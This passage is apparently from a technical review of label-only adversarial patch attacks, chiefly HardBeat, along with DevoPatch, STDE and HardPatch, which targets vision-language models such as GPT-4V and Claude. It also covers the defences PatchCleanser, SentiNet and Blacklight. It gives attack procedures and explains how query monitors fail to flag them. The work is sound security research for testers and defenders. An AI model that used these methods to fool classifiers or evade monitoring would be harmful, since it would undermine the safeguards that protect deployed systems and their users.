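Tao and colleagues also tried three attacks that normally use the model's scores. Bandits and SPSA score the patch once with random noise added and once with the same noise subtracted, then use the difference to decide how far to move the patch along that noise. Sparse-RS changes some pixels at random and keeps the change if the score improves. The adapted versions use only whether the label changes, so most of their trials provide no information. The table covers the only two models on which these attacks were compared, both ResNet18.

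| Attack | CIFAR-10 above 90% | Above 50% | Above 10% | SVHN above 90% | Above 50% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits without scores | 0 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| SPSA without scores | 1 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 6 | 29 |
| Sparse-RS without scores | 3 | 9 | 23 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| HSJA | 0 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 35 |
| HardBeat | 7 | 25 | 60 | 4 | 34 | 74 |

On CIFAR-10, the best baseline is therefore Sparse-RS, a plain random search run here without the information it was designed to use. It beats HSJA at every threshold in the table. Tao and colleagues should have run it on the other six models too, where they used only HSJA, GRAPHITE and SparseEvo. HardBeat's lead above 90% is smaller against Sparse-RS, at seven pairs to three, and could be due to chance. Its lead above 50%, at 25 pairs to 9, is too large to be due to chance.

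Sparse-RS might have done even better. Tao and colleagues describe the version that Croce and colleagues designed for scattered pixels, not the patch version, which repaints whole squares. A label-only form of the patch version would be a more demanding baseline than any in the paper. Its only rule would be to keep any change that doesn't lower the ASR on the attack images.

With scores and 100,000 queries, Croce and colleagues' universal patches reached success rates of 71% to 73%. Those patches covered 5% of an ImageNet picture and had to work in random places and on any source class. By the same calculation as before, HardBeat's average on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 is between 29% and 39%, for a single source class and a fixed place. HardBeat did much worse even though its goal was easier, which gives a rough idea of how much scores help, but the networks, budgets and numbers of adjustable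 pixels differ too much for an exact comparison.

The instructions for Tao and colleagues' released program explain how to run HardBeat but don't mention the baselines, so a reader who wants to check the adaptations would probably have to rebuild them.

### Missing comparisons: full access and transfer

For a model's owner, the most useful missing comparison is a gradient-based attack on every pair with the same patch size. Tao and colleagues consider the pairs with near-zero success rates inherently robust because an attack with full access to the model had limited success, but they give no figures for that attack in the text.

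A model may still be vulnerable when an attack fails, even if the attacker had full access to it. Feng and colleagues compared two full-access attacks on 90 pairs of traffic signs. The first optimised a square patch covering 6.88% of the picture, in each corner and in the centre, and its success rate passed 80% on only 4 pairs. The second, the gradient-based form of GRAPHITE, could choose the shape and position of the changed area and passed 80% on 84 pairs. Its successful patches were slightly smaller on average, at 6.35% of the picture. Both attacks' patches had to work under simulated changes of viewpoint, which HardBeat doesn't attempt. A tester who had run only the first attack would have called 86 pairs robust, though nearly all of them were vulnerable to a patch of another shape.

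The number of pairs for which HardBeat's ASR stays near zero is therefore an upper limit on the number that resist small patches. Before calling a pair robust, a tester should at least run the gradient-based attack from several starting patterns and in many positions, and report its highest ASR.

The paper also has no transfer attack, in which the attacker makes a patch on their own network and hopes it works on the target. This omission probably matters less with 50,000 queries. When Croce and colleagues made universal patches on a ResNet and tried them on a VGG network, the success rates were 3.3% and 1.3%, depending on the method. An attacker might do better by making the patch on several networks, as Brown and colleagues did for the toaster sticker. The attacker might also use a transferred patch as HardBeat's starting pattern.

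### Is one weak pair enough?

Tao and colleagues concede that HardBeat doesn't succeed on all class pairs, but they compare finding several weak pairs to finding several vulnerabilities in a piece of software, any of which someone could exploit. The comparison is right for a defender, because a model with seven pairs above a 90% attack success rate has a problem, however well it resists attacks on the other 83.

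An attacker who only wants to show that a model is unsafe can pick the easiest pair of source and target classes. But one who wants a particular frog classified as a dog can't choose the pair, and on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 a pair chosen in advance has about an 8% chance of a success rate above 90%.

The usual budget of 50,000 queries covers one attempt, and an attacker who tries the 90 pairs in random order will need about 11 attempts on average to reach the first of the seven easy pairs, or roughly 570,000 queries in total. Giving up early on slow pairs would reduce this figure, since about half of the strongest pairs passed 70% within 10,000 queries.

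The comparison with software is also limited because several successful pairs may share one weakness. Most of the successful CIFAR-10 pairs have car, bird or cat as the target class. Tao and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise these classes partly by low-level features, such as the colours of a few pixels. If one such feature makes the model classify frogs, deer and dogs as birds, the three pairs are one weakness counted three times. A tester can check this by trying each finished patch on the other source classes. If a single "bird" patch works on most of them, the count of pairs overstates the number of separate faults and understates how many source classes one patch can affect.

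### The tests on Azure and Clarifai

Tao and colleagues also attacked models on Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, two commercial services where customers can train and query image classifiers. They uploaded SVHN's house-number digits to each service to train a model. They did not deploy either model, and nobody else could use them. The tests are therefore evidence about models trained for one customer, not about a product with real users or how a company would react to an attack.

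The attacker had 10 attack images instead of 100, and 240 queries instead of 50,000. Tao and colleagues chose ten class pairs for each service and measured each patch on 100 test images.

| Service | Accuracy without a patch | HardBeat, average ASR | HardBeat, range over ten pairs | HSJA, average ASR | HSJA, range over ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 94.8% | 74% | 57% to 90% | 60% | 38% to 83% |
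| Clarifai | 89.0% | 74% | 54% to 93% | 53% | 27% to 87% |

HardBeat did better than HSJA on all twenty pairs, so its lead is probably real for the pairs tested. With 100 test images, each ASR has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

The closest thing to a repeated run is a second attack on the same ten Clarifai pairs, in which Tao and colleagues added random noise to the attack images to test a defence. The average ASR fell only from 74% to 70%, but the ASR of individual pairs changed by 9 points on average, and that of the 7-to-4 pair rose from 76% to 97%. The added noise may explain some of these changes. The averages are therefore more reliable than any single figure, including the 93% that HardBeat reached on its best pair.

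HSJA is also not the strongest baseline for such a small budget. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) guided a label-only attack with a network the attacker already had. At budgets of 100 and 250 queries, it succeeded about five times as often as the attacks it was compared with. Those tests attacked single pictures, so the gain may not carry over to universal patches, but help from another network seems to matter most at budgets around 240 queries.

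### How could 240 queries be enough?

The online results look odd next to the local ones. On the two local SVHN models, HardBeat had 208 times as many queries and ten times as many attack images as in the online test, yet its ASR was 50% or lower for 56 of the 90 pairs on one model and 57 on the other. Its average ASR was at most 46% on either model. Tao and colleagues present the online test as evidence that the attack is practical and don't discuss the difference.

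The choice of pairs must partly explain the reported success rates. Seven of the ten Clarifai pairs have "4" as the target digit, and the other three have "3". Ten pairs drawn at random from the 90 possible would have only two targets about once in three million draws. The Azure list is more varied, but it shares only one pair, 0-to-4, with the Clarifai list. The paper gives no rule for the selection. If Tao and colleagues picked pairs that had looked promising on each service, an average of 74% is unremarkable, because the ten best pairs on each local SVHN model average at least 83%.

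The starting patch was probably already good on many of these pairs, because selection alone doesn't explain the small number of queries. With ten attack images, 240 queries allow only 24 tests of a patch. If HardBeat tried at most two noises per image in each round, as the published pictures suggest, the direction it estimated from each image was typically about 84° off, even in the ideal case. A few such rounds are unlikely to turn a useless patch into one that works 74% of the time.

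HSJA's results suggest that the online models were also easier to fool. With 50,000 queries, HSJA passed 80% on one of the 180 local SVHN pairs, but with only 240 queries it did so on three of the twenty online pairs. HSJA works better with fewer attack images, which may account for some of the difference, but the difference is still better evidence about the models than about the attack.

One possible reason is that a model tends to output a particular label when something hides part of the digit. If the Clarifai model tends to output "4" in such cases, almost any patch will have a high ASR for pairs that end in 4, which would also explain the choice of pairs. The model's lower accuracy is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. A tester could check this by pasting a plain grey square and a few random patterns on the same test images and counting how often the model returns the target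 label. The paper reports neither these controls nor the ASR of the starting patches.

Two further experiments would show how much of the 74% is due to the pairs and how much to the models. One would attack the local SVHN models with 10 images and 240 queries. The other would attack all 90 pairs on each service. This would take 21,600 queries per service, less than half of what HardBeat uses on a single local pair, and measuring every patch on 100 test images would add 9,000.

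## Other label-only searches and larger models

Tao and colleagues tested HardBeat only on classifiers of small pictures. Researchers have also used only a model's answers to attack classifiers of full-size photographs, face recognition systems, video models and chatbots that answer questions about pictures. Most of these attacks make a new patch for every input, and one of them uses answers that reveal far more than a class label would.

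### Universal noise from labels

Hogan and Kailkhura looked for one pattern of faint noise that would change the label of almost any picture, with no target class. The noise covers the whole picture, so on CIFAR-10 the search has 3,072 numbers to set. Like Cheng and colleagues, they look for the direction in which the weakest noise is enough to change the labels:

1. The attacker measures the strength needed in the current direction. They raise or lower it by 1% at a time until the labels change, then narrow the gap by repeated halving.
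2. They add a small random change to the direction and measure again.
3. If the changed direction needs less strength, they move towards it, and if it needs more, they move away.

At first, Hogan and Kailkhura required every picture in the sample to change its label. This was hard to optimise, probably because the result depends only on the picture that is hardest to change, so they tried two alternatives. ProbAttack requires only a chosen share of the pictures to change. NormAttack measures the strength for each picture separately and combines the strengths into one number, so progress on any picture improves it.

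The method has no published query count, but it must need many queries. If NormAttack needs ten queries to measure one picture, a sample of 100 pictures takes 1,000 queries per direction and 2,000 per step. A budget of 50,000 queries would then allow 25 steps in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

They tested the noise on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and a small network with 82.5% accuracy. The text gives a success rate of 100% for strong enough noise, but the graph's caption gives 90% as the best possible result. The caption is more accurate, because noise that overwhelms the picture makes the model give every picture the same label, and about one in ten already had that label. A high success rate therefore means little unless the noise is also weak.

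*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) also made universal noise from labels, but on ImageNet. It used 500 pictures and 1,000 iterations, and noise made on one network changed more than 30% of labels on each of the other networks tested. If every iteration queried all 500 pictures, the attack took 500,000 queries. These results suggest that a universal label-only search can work on large pictures, at least when the attacker can alter every pixel.

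### DevoPatch: moving the corners of a pasted picture

DevoPatch, the attack in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, searches for a patch's position and size rather than its colours. The attacker takes a picture that the model already assigns to the target class, cuts a rectangle out of it, and pastes the rectangle at the same place on the picture under attack. Four whole numbers give the positions of the rectangle's top, left, bottom and right edges. The goal is to find the smallest rectangle that still produces the target label.

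The search begins with ten large rectangles that all produce the target label. It then uses differential evolution, a form of genetic search that makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two members of the pool to the best one. Here is one step on a picture 224 pixels wide and high, with invented numbers:

| | Top | Left | Bottom | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rectangle so far | 40 | 50 | 170 | 180 |
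| Rectangle A, picked at random | 52 | 44 | 176 | 190 |
| Rectangle B, picked at random | 45 | 50 | 180 | 187 |
| A minus B | 7 | −6 | −4 | 3 |
| Best plus the difference | 47 | 44 | 166 | 183 |
| Random change of −1, 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Candidate | 48 | 44 | 165 | 182 |

The best rectangle measures 130 by 130 pixels and covers 33.7% of the picture. The candidate measures 117 by 138 and covers 32.2%. The attacker pastes the candidate and sends one query. If the model returns the target label, the candidate's score is its area, and the candidate replaces the largest rectangle in the pool if it is smaller than that rectangle. If the model returns any other label, the attacker drops the candidate.

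The published procedure queries the model on every candidate, which wastes some queries. A candidate with a larger area than everything in the pool can't enter the pool, regardless of the model's output. The attacker knows each candidate's area beforehand and can discard these candidates without querying the model.

### Why four whole numbers need fewer queries

A 224 by 224 picture has about 620 million possible rectangles, each defined by four numbers. A patch of fixed shape that covers 10% of the picture has about 15,000 colour values, and the number of ways to set them has more than 36,000 digits. Estimating a direction for 15,000 values takes far more random noise samples than trying out changes to four numbers.

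The size of the space is only part of the explanation. HardBeat keeps the patch's area fixed and tries to raise the ASR, so the labels are its only measure of progress. DevoPatch starts from a successful attack and tries to reduce the area, which the attacker can calculate without a query. It needs the label only to check whether a smaller patch still works, and every smaller patch that does is an improvement.

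The target picture also supplies the colours. DevoPatch's targeted attacks almost always failed when the target picture was plain white, blue, green, yellow or pink. Photographs from the internet worked about as well as pictures from ImageNet, so the attacker doesn't need the model's training data.

### What DevoPatch's results mean

On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, DevoPatch always reached the chosen label on ResNet-152, a vision transformer (ViT-B) and MLP-Mixer, with patches that covered 24% to 26% of the picture on average. When given only labels, the textured version of PatchAttack succeeded on 82% of pictures on ResNet-152, using patches of about the same size and ten times as many queries.

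DevoPatch's 100% success rate is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because if the first rectangles fail, it falls back on pasting almost the whole target picture, which the model already labels as the attacker wishes. The patch area is a better measure, and it is about five times HardBeat's limit. If a quarter of a picture is taken from a photograph of a dog, the picture contains part of a dog, so the label "dog" is not entirely wrong.

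The reported query counts also understate what a real attack would need. DevoPatch averaged about 1,260 queries per targeted attack, counting only the queries made until the area reached its minimum. An attacker can't know at that point that no smaller rectangle will turn up, so a real attack would continue for longer. More queries help somewhat. In an earlier setting, increasing the pool from five rectangles to 30 reduced the average area from 29.5% to 22.3% and raised the query count from 739 to 4,125.

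DevoPatch did better on face verification, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. The tests covered three networks, FaceNet, CosFace and ArcFace, and two collections of face photographs. To impersonate someone, the attacker pastes part of that person's face onto the attacker's own photograph. This succeeded on all 400 pairs in each test, with patches covering 4.6% to 12.4% of the picture and 960 to 1,080 queries. Making the model treat two photographs of one person as different people took patches covering 2.6% to 11.1%. DevoPatch needs few enough queries to serve as a first check for someone testing such a system.

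### Why the pasted piece may fail on another picture

DevoPatch fits each patch to one picture, so its patches aren't universal. It shrinks the rectangle until the smaller pieces it tries no longer fool the model, so the finished patch only just works on that picture. Suppose the source picture shows a frog on the left, and the patch covers most of the frog with part of a bird. In another picture the frog may be on the right, where the same patch wouldn't cover it.

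The patches are also closely fitted to the network. When the developers tested finished targeted examples on a different network, only 10% to 20% still produced the target label.

A tester could make the search universal by accepting a rectangle only if it produces the target label on, say, 80 of 100 attack images. Each candidate would take 100 queries instead of one, so 1,300 candidates would take 130,000. The rectangle would probably also have to be larger to cover enough of the frog in most pictures. The DevoPatch paper does not test this version.

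### Patches on video

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the same idea to video models, which give a short clip a label such as "surfing" or "billiards". The clips had 16 or 32 frames. The paper's attack, STDE, pastes in rectangles from a clip of the target class. For each frame, it searches over four whole numbers and a switch that decides whether the frame gets a patch, so a 16-frame clip has 64 whole numbers and 16 switches.

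The rectangles change as in DevoPatch. A frame keeps its patch only if it has one in the best candidate and in at least one of two others picked at random, which pushes the search towards patching fewer frames. The attack then turns the patch on or off in one or two random frames, so a frame can get its patch back. The score is the total patched area, with a bonus when patches in different frames overlap.

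Jiang and colleagues tested three networks (C3D, Non-local and TPN) on one clip from each class of two collections, UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. STDE succeeded on every clip:

| Collection | Network | Area, any wrong label | Queries | Area, chosen label | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 4.1% | 2,600 | 18.7% | 2,700 |
| UCF-101 | Non-local | 0.7% | 2,620 | 9.3% | 2,820 |
| UCF-101 | TPN | 3.6% | 2,730 | 9.4% | 2,850 |
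| Kinetics-400 | C3D | 2.1% | 1,800 | 26.1% | 8,310 |
| Kinetics-400 | Non-local | 1.0% | 2,783 | 7.0% | 3,751 |
| Kinetics-400 | TPN | 6.1% | 2,798 | 20.0% | 3,677 |

Like DevoPatch, STDE starts from patches that already fool the model, so patch area is a more informative measure than success rate. Without the switches, the average patch area for a chosen label on the Non-local network and Kinetics-400 rose from 7.0% to 18.4%, with nearly the same number of queries. STDE makes a separate set of patches for each clip, so its results don't show whether one patch would fool the model in many videos.

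### BB-Patch needs scores

In *BB-PATCH*, Kumar, Gupta and Buduru (2024) present a universal patch made in what they call a "true black-box setting" and test it on ImageNet. A tester could easily take it for a label-only method that works on large images.

BB-Patch is a score-based attack, like STROKE and PatchBandit, rather than a label-only one. It adds random noise to the patch, measures how the model's cross-entropy loss changes, and uses the change to estimate a gradient. The attacker needs scores because cross-entropy is calculated from the probability that the model gives to a label. Unlike STROKE and PatchBandit, BB-Patch makes one patch for many pictures.

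The patch is untargeted. On ImageNet, it reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 68% to 34% and VGG16's from 64% to 36%. Kumar and colleagues give neither the number of queries nor the size of the patch, so nobody can tell whether their search needs more queries than HardBeat for a patch of the same size.

Their transfer results are also oddly uniform. The patch made on ResNet50 reduced accuracy to 34.21% on ResNet50, 34.22% on VGG16 and 34.21% on MobileNet, although the three networks differ in design and in accuracy without a patch. A tester should reproduce these figures before relying on them.

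### When the answer is a sentence

A large vision-language model takes a picture and a written prompt and answers in text. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, describe their attack, HardPatch, as the first on such models that uses only the answers. It works on one picture and prompt at a time:

1. The attacker divides the picture into 49 equal regions.
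2. They black out one region at a time, and compare the model's answer with its answer to the untouched picture. The regions whose loss changes the answer most come first.
3. They fill the first region with random noise.
4. They try 200 small random changes to the noise and average those that bring the answer closer to the text they want. The region's pixels then move in that direction. This step runs 100 times.
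5. If the answer is still not close enough, they continue with the next region, up to a maximum of four.

To measure how close two answers are, the attacker uses a separate network, the text part of CLIP, to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. Ai and colleagues stop a targeted attack when the answer's similarity to the wanted text passes 0.8, and an untargeted attack when its similarity to the original answer falls below 0.6.

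"Label-only" means something different when the model returns sentences instead of class labels. Suppose the model first describes a picture as "a brown dog running on a beach" and, after a slight change to the picture, as "a dog on sand". A classifier would return "dog" both times, so the attacker would learn nothing. With sentences, the attacker can see that the similarity has fallen and keep the change. This lets the attacker rank failed attempts without confidence scores, much as a score-based attack does with them. HardPatch's results therefore don't indicate how well an attack would do with class labels.

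Success is also less clear-cut. Ai and colleagues define a targeted success as an exact match with the target text, but their main results are average similarities. The table gives their ranges on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, for the target text "Unknown". The ranges cover classification, captioning and question answering on four models (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP). The second row instead has one average for each of the first three models.

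| Picture | Similarity to the target text |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| Regions blacked out, no noise | 0.46 to 0.48 |
| One region attacked | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| Two regions | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Four regions in random order | 0.67 to 0.74 |
| Four regions, most sensitive first | 0.80 to 0.88 |

The scale effectively starts at about 0.4, because even unrelated answers have some similarity to "Unknown". An average of 0.84 doesn't mean that 84% of attacks succeeded. Results on ImageNet and on a set of AI-generated pictures were similar.

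Ranking the regions helps, since two well-chosen regions did about as well as four random ones. The ranking takes only 50 queries, so it is the easiest part of HardPatch for a tester to reuse. The second row is a control showing that hiding part of the picture doesn't by itself produce the target text.

A tester who repeats the experiment should first send the same unmodified image several times. If the model words its answer differently each time, some of the measured changes in similarity are due to chance. The tester should also report how many answers contained the target statement, which is easier to interpret than an average cosine similarity.

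### Problems with HardPatch's published details

Ai and colleagues report 100 to 300 queries per attack, and 150 in one comparison, but their settings imply far more. The ranking takes 50 queries, and the first region takes 100 steps of 200 changes each, or 20,000 queries. One region was usually not enough to reach 0.8, so a typical targeted attack should take tens of thousands of queries.

The 150 figure equals the 50 ranking queries plus 100 steps, so the paper may count each batch of 200 changes as one query. The running times don't settle this, because one table gives 3 to 10 seconds per attack and another gives 2.4 minutes, while 20,000 queries at the stated 0.1 seconds each would take more than half an hour. A tester who pays per query should plan for 20,000 queries per region until a trial run shows otherwise.

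HardPatch also uses the noise formula printed in the HardBeat paper, which mostly brightens the patch. HardPatch counts helpful changes as 1 and all others as 0 and, unlike HardBeat, doesn't subtract the mean, so the brightening shared by all the changes doesn't cancel out. In an average over 100 helpful changes, this brightening would be more than four times as large as the typical random part. If the program follows the paper, each update mainly lightens the region.

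It is also unclear whether HardPatch makes patches in the usual sense. Ai and colleagues limit pixel changes in most attacks to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to reconcile with replacing a region with random noise. If the limit applies to the difference from the original picture, HardPatch adds faint noise to a few regions.

### Universal attacks on vision-language models

Ai and colleagues also tried a universal version, with the same regions and the same noise for all pictures and prompts. It needed more queries and reached lower similarities in targeted attacks, which they attribute to the sensitive regions lying in different places in different pictures. They ranked the regions on the whole test set and then attacked the same set, so the result doesn't measure success on new pictures. In a separate experiment on BLIP-2, attacks built on one collection and tested on pictures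 from another reached similarities of 0.72 and 0.74, but the paper doesn't specify whether these used the universal version. *Pandora's Box*, a 2024 paper that Ai and colleagues cite, also covers universal attacks on such models.

HardPatch was tested on commercial models that have long since been replaced. It reached an average similarity of 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5, both below its own threshold. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) covers much newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and reports better results on all three than an earlier attack. But it uses gradients, which outsiders must take from other networks. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also makes its universal noise on a substitute model. Neither paper tests what an attacker could achieve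 using only the target model's answers.

### Choosing a search for a larger target

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What it searches | Search rule | Queries | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAttack | Labels | A direction for noise on the whole picture | Random changes, judged by the strength needed | Not published | Yes |
| DevoPatch | Labels | 4 whole numbers | Differential evolution | About 1,300 per picture | No |
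| STDE | Labels | 4 whole numbers and a switch per frame | Differential evolution | 1,800 to 8,310 per clip | No |
| BB-Patch | Scores | The patch's colours | Estimated gradient | Not published | Yes |
| HardPatch | Text | Up to 4 of 49 regions, and their colours | Ranking, then an estimated direction | 100 to 300 reported, about 20,000 per region implied | Only in a weaker version |

DevoPatch and STDE are the obvious choices for a single photograph, face or clip when the model returns only labels. None of the five attacks produces a small universal patch for a large classifier from labels alone. Searches up to December 2026 found no work from 2025 or 2026 that makes such patches on high-resolution pictures or tests HardBeat directly.

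A tester would therefore have to adapt HardBeat, and the main obstacle is the number of colour values. On a 224 by 224 picture, a patch covering the same share of the area would measure 49 by 49 pixels and have 7,203 colour values instead of 147. By Xu and colleagues' formula, ten noises per image would give a direction about 88° off, barely better than a random guess. Matching the small patch's 78° would take about 520 noises per image. With 100 attack images, a single round would then exceed the budget of 50,000 queries.

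One remedy is to build the large patch from 49 squares of 7 by 7 pixels, each in a single colour. The search would again be over 147 numbers, and the budget would cover as many rounds as before. Aha! benefited from a similar simplification of its noise. It is not known whether such a coarse patch would fool a large classifier, but the model's owner can test this first with gradients, without using any queries.

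The number of class pairs is the other obstacle. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs, so no one can attack them all as Tao and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. The tester should attack either a random sample of pairs or the pairs whose confusion would do the most harm, and should publish the selection rule before the first query.

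## Testing defences

Tao and colleagues tested three published defences against HardBeat. PatchCleanser is designed to recover the right label from a patched picture, SentiNet to recognise a patched picture, and Blacklight to detect that someone is developing a patch. Tao and colleagues conclude that all three fail, but their figures for PatchCleanser come from a test that the defence could hardly pass.

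### PatchCleanser: covering the patch with masks

A patch has no effect if something covers it. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, therefore use a set of masks, blank squares placed so that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. The default is 36 masks, with six positions along each side of the picture. The defence works as follows:

1. It applies each mask in turn and records the model's label. If all 36 labels agree, that label is the answer.
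2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label, leaves it in place, and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one.
3. If all the second-round labels match the first mask's label, that label is the answer.
4. If no minority label passes this test, the majority label is the answer.

A mask that covers the patch leaves a clean picture, so adding a second mask should not change the predicted label. If the first mask is elsewhere, the patch is still visible, and one of the second masks will cover it and produce a different label from the rest.

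A tester can also certify the defence on a clean picture with a known label by trying every pair of masks on it. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the model is right every time, no single patch of the assumed size can make the defence return a wrong label for that picture, whatever the patch's colours and position. Certified accuracy is the share of clean test pictures that pass. The guarantee holds even against attackers with full access to the model, so it also covers HardBeat.

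### Why 7 by 7 on 32 by 32 is a hard case

The masks must be larger than the patch, because only a few positions are available. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions per side, the step s between masks and the mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up, and m = p + s − 1.

With n = 32, p = 7 and k = 6, s is 5 and m is 11. One mask hides 121 of the 1,024 pixels (12%), and two can hide 24%, which may cover a frog's head or the stroke that distinguishes an 8 from a 3. Masks of 7 by 7 pixels would hide less, but the defence would need all 676 positions, and certifying one picture would require checking 228,826 mask combinations instead of 666.

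Tao and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 0.17% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on SVHN. They attribute this to the large masks, which change the labels of clean pictures, but mask size can't be the whole explanation. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch with HardBeat's share of the area (4.79%) measures 49 by 49 pixels, and each mask again hides about 12% of the picture. Yet Xiang and colleagues certified 59.0% of ImageNet pictures against a smaller patch (3% of the area) and 46.1% against a larger one (64 by 64 pixels, or 8.2%).

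Certified accuracy depends heavily on how the model is trained. Xiang and colleagues usually train it on pictures with random parts blanked out, so that it learns to cope with masks. The table shows certified accuracy with and without this step. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pictures to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Pictures | Patch area | Network | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
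| SVHN | 2.4% | ResNet | 0.9% | 65.3% |
| SVHN | 2.4% | Vision transformer | 18.4% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | ResNet | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | Vision transformer | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet | 2% | ResNet | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet | 2% | Vision transformer | 59.4% | 62.1% |

An ordinary ResNet on SVHN is thus close to zero even with a patch half the size of HardBeat's. Tao and colleagues don't mention training their models with masks.

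The larger problem is that they ran the certificate on pictures that already had a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a clean picture passes and a patch changes its label, the patched picture must fail. Masking the patch restores the original label, which breaks the agreement the certificate requires.

They also show how misleading the resulting figure is. They attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with a patch covering 2% of each picture and defended the model with the method from *PatchCURE* (2023), which builds on PatchCleanser's pairs of masks. The defended model labelled 91.0% of the patched pictures correctly, although only 0.2% passed the certificate. Without the defence, it labelled only 0.8% correctly.

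HardBeat's certified accuracy of 0.17% is therefore compatible with either a working or a failed defence, though there is some evidence that the defence failed. HardBeat's average ASR on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 is below 40%, so many patched pictures probably kept their labels and could have passed, but almost none did. Tao and colleagues also report that PatchCleanser failed to improve accuracy on patched pictures in most cases. This measurement is more relevant, but the paper itself gives no figures for it. At most, their test shows that PatchCleanser doesn't protect small classifiers that haven't been prepared for masks, and it doesn't measure the defence on large pictures.

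### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Masking is still the leading approach. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes it as more accurate than the older approach of voting over many small views of the picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's pairs of masks to classifiers that give a picture several labels. The next table compares defences on ImageNet, each against a patch of 32 by 32 pixels on a picture of 224 by 224, or 2% of the area. The figures for PatchCURE, voting and MRCert come from Zhou and colleagues.

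| Defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified on clean pictures | Certificate also survives any such patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | Impossible |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| Voting over small views | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | Not reported |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The last column matters once a model is in use, when nobody knows whether a picture already has a patch. MRCert handles this uncertainty by testing combinations of up to four masks. On ImageNet pictures that Zhou and colleagues had attacked with the 2% patch, it labelled 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%. PatchCURE labelled 62.2% correctly but certified none.

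MRCert's guarantee stops applying at about the size of HardBeat's patch. Guaranteeing that a certificate survives one patch requires the same condition that PatchCURE needs against two. PatchCURE can't meet that condition on any picture when the patches are 48 by 48 pixels or larger, and HardBeat's would be 49 by 49.

The highest figure in the table, 75.5%, comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch, and then takes a vote. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks this coverage needs, but they don't prove that the vote gives the right answer. If the labels disagree, the defence returns a class that has exactly six votes. However, the attacker influences every picture on which the patch is still visible, and might give a wrong class six votes too. Until someone rules this out, the figure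 is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. A closer comparison is the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for an older defence that only has to detect a patch, an easier task.

By Lyu and colleagues' own formula and settings, CertMask needs 1,176 masks per picture for a 2% patch. PatchCleanser needs 36 when its first-round predictions agree, as they usually do on clean pictures. Yet Lyu and colleagues also present CertMask as faster, because its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square.

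### SentiNet: does the region carry its label?

SentiNet cuts out the part of a picture most responsible for its label and pastes it onto a set of clean pictures. If most of them then get the original picture's label, the part is probably a patch. Tao and colleagues tested SentiNet on CIFAR-10 class pairs for which HardBeat's ASR was above 60%, and its average detection accuracy was 50.53%. SentiNet's developers had reported detecting 98.5% of the white-box patches made with Brown and colleagues' method. Tao and colleagues attribute the gap to HardBeat's lack of access to the model, which they say makes its patches less strongly correlated with the target class.

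This may be right, but the two figures come from different experiments, and the paper doesn't report how SentiNet did against a white-box patch on the same CIFAR-10 models. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate either.

Another explanation is that HardBeat's task ties each patch to one source class. A frog-to-bird patch, for example, only has to work on frogs. If SentiNet pastes it on trucks and ships, their labels may not change, however the attacker made the patch. A tester can separate the two explanations by making a gradient-based patch for the same class pair and running SentiNet on both patches, first with clean pictures from all classes and then with clean frogs only. If SentiNet catches both patches with frogs and misses both with mixed pictures, the choice of clean pictures explains the misses, and the defender can fix the problem by testing each source class separately.

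### Blacklight and later query monitors

Blacklight checks the queries instead of the patch. It stores a compact fingerprint of every picture it receives and flags a new picture whose fingerprint matches an earlier one, because most attacks send long series of nearly identical pictures. In this test, Blacklight flagged only 0.2% of HardBeat's queries on average, while the attack reached an average ASR of 70% on ten class pairs of the Clarifai model.

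On seven of the ten pairs, Blacklight flagged nothing. On the other three, it flagged at most three of the 240 queries, all after the 160th, so even blocking the account at the first flag would have stopped the attack late. A longer attack would give Blacklight more chances to detect it. If Blacklight still flagged 0.2% of queries, an attack of 50,000 queries would produce about 100 flags. The paper does not report how often Blacklight detects HardBeat in its ordinary form or how many innocent users it would flag.

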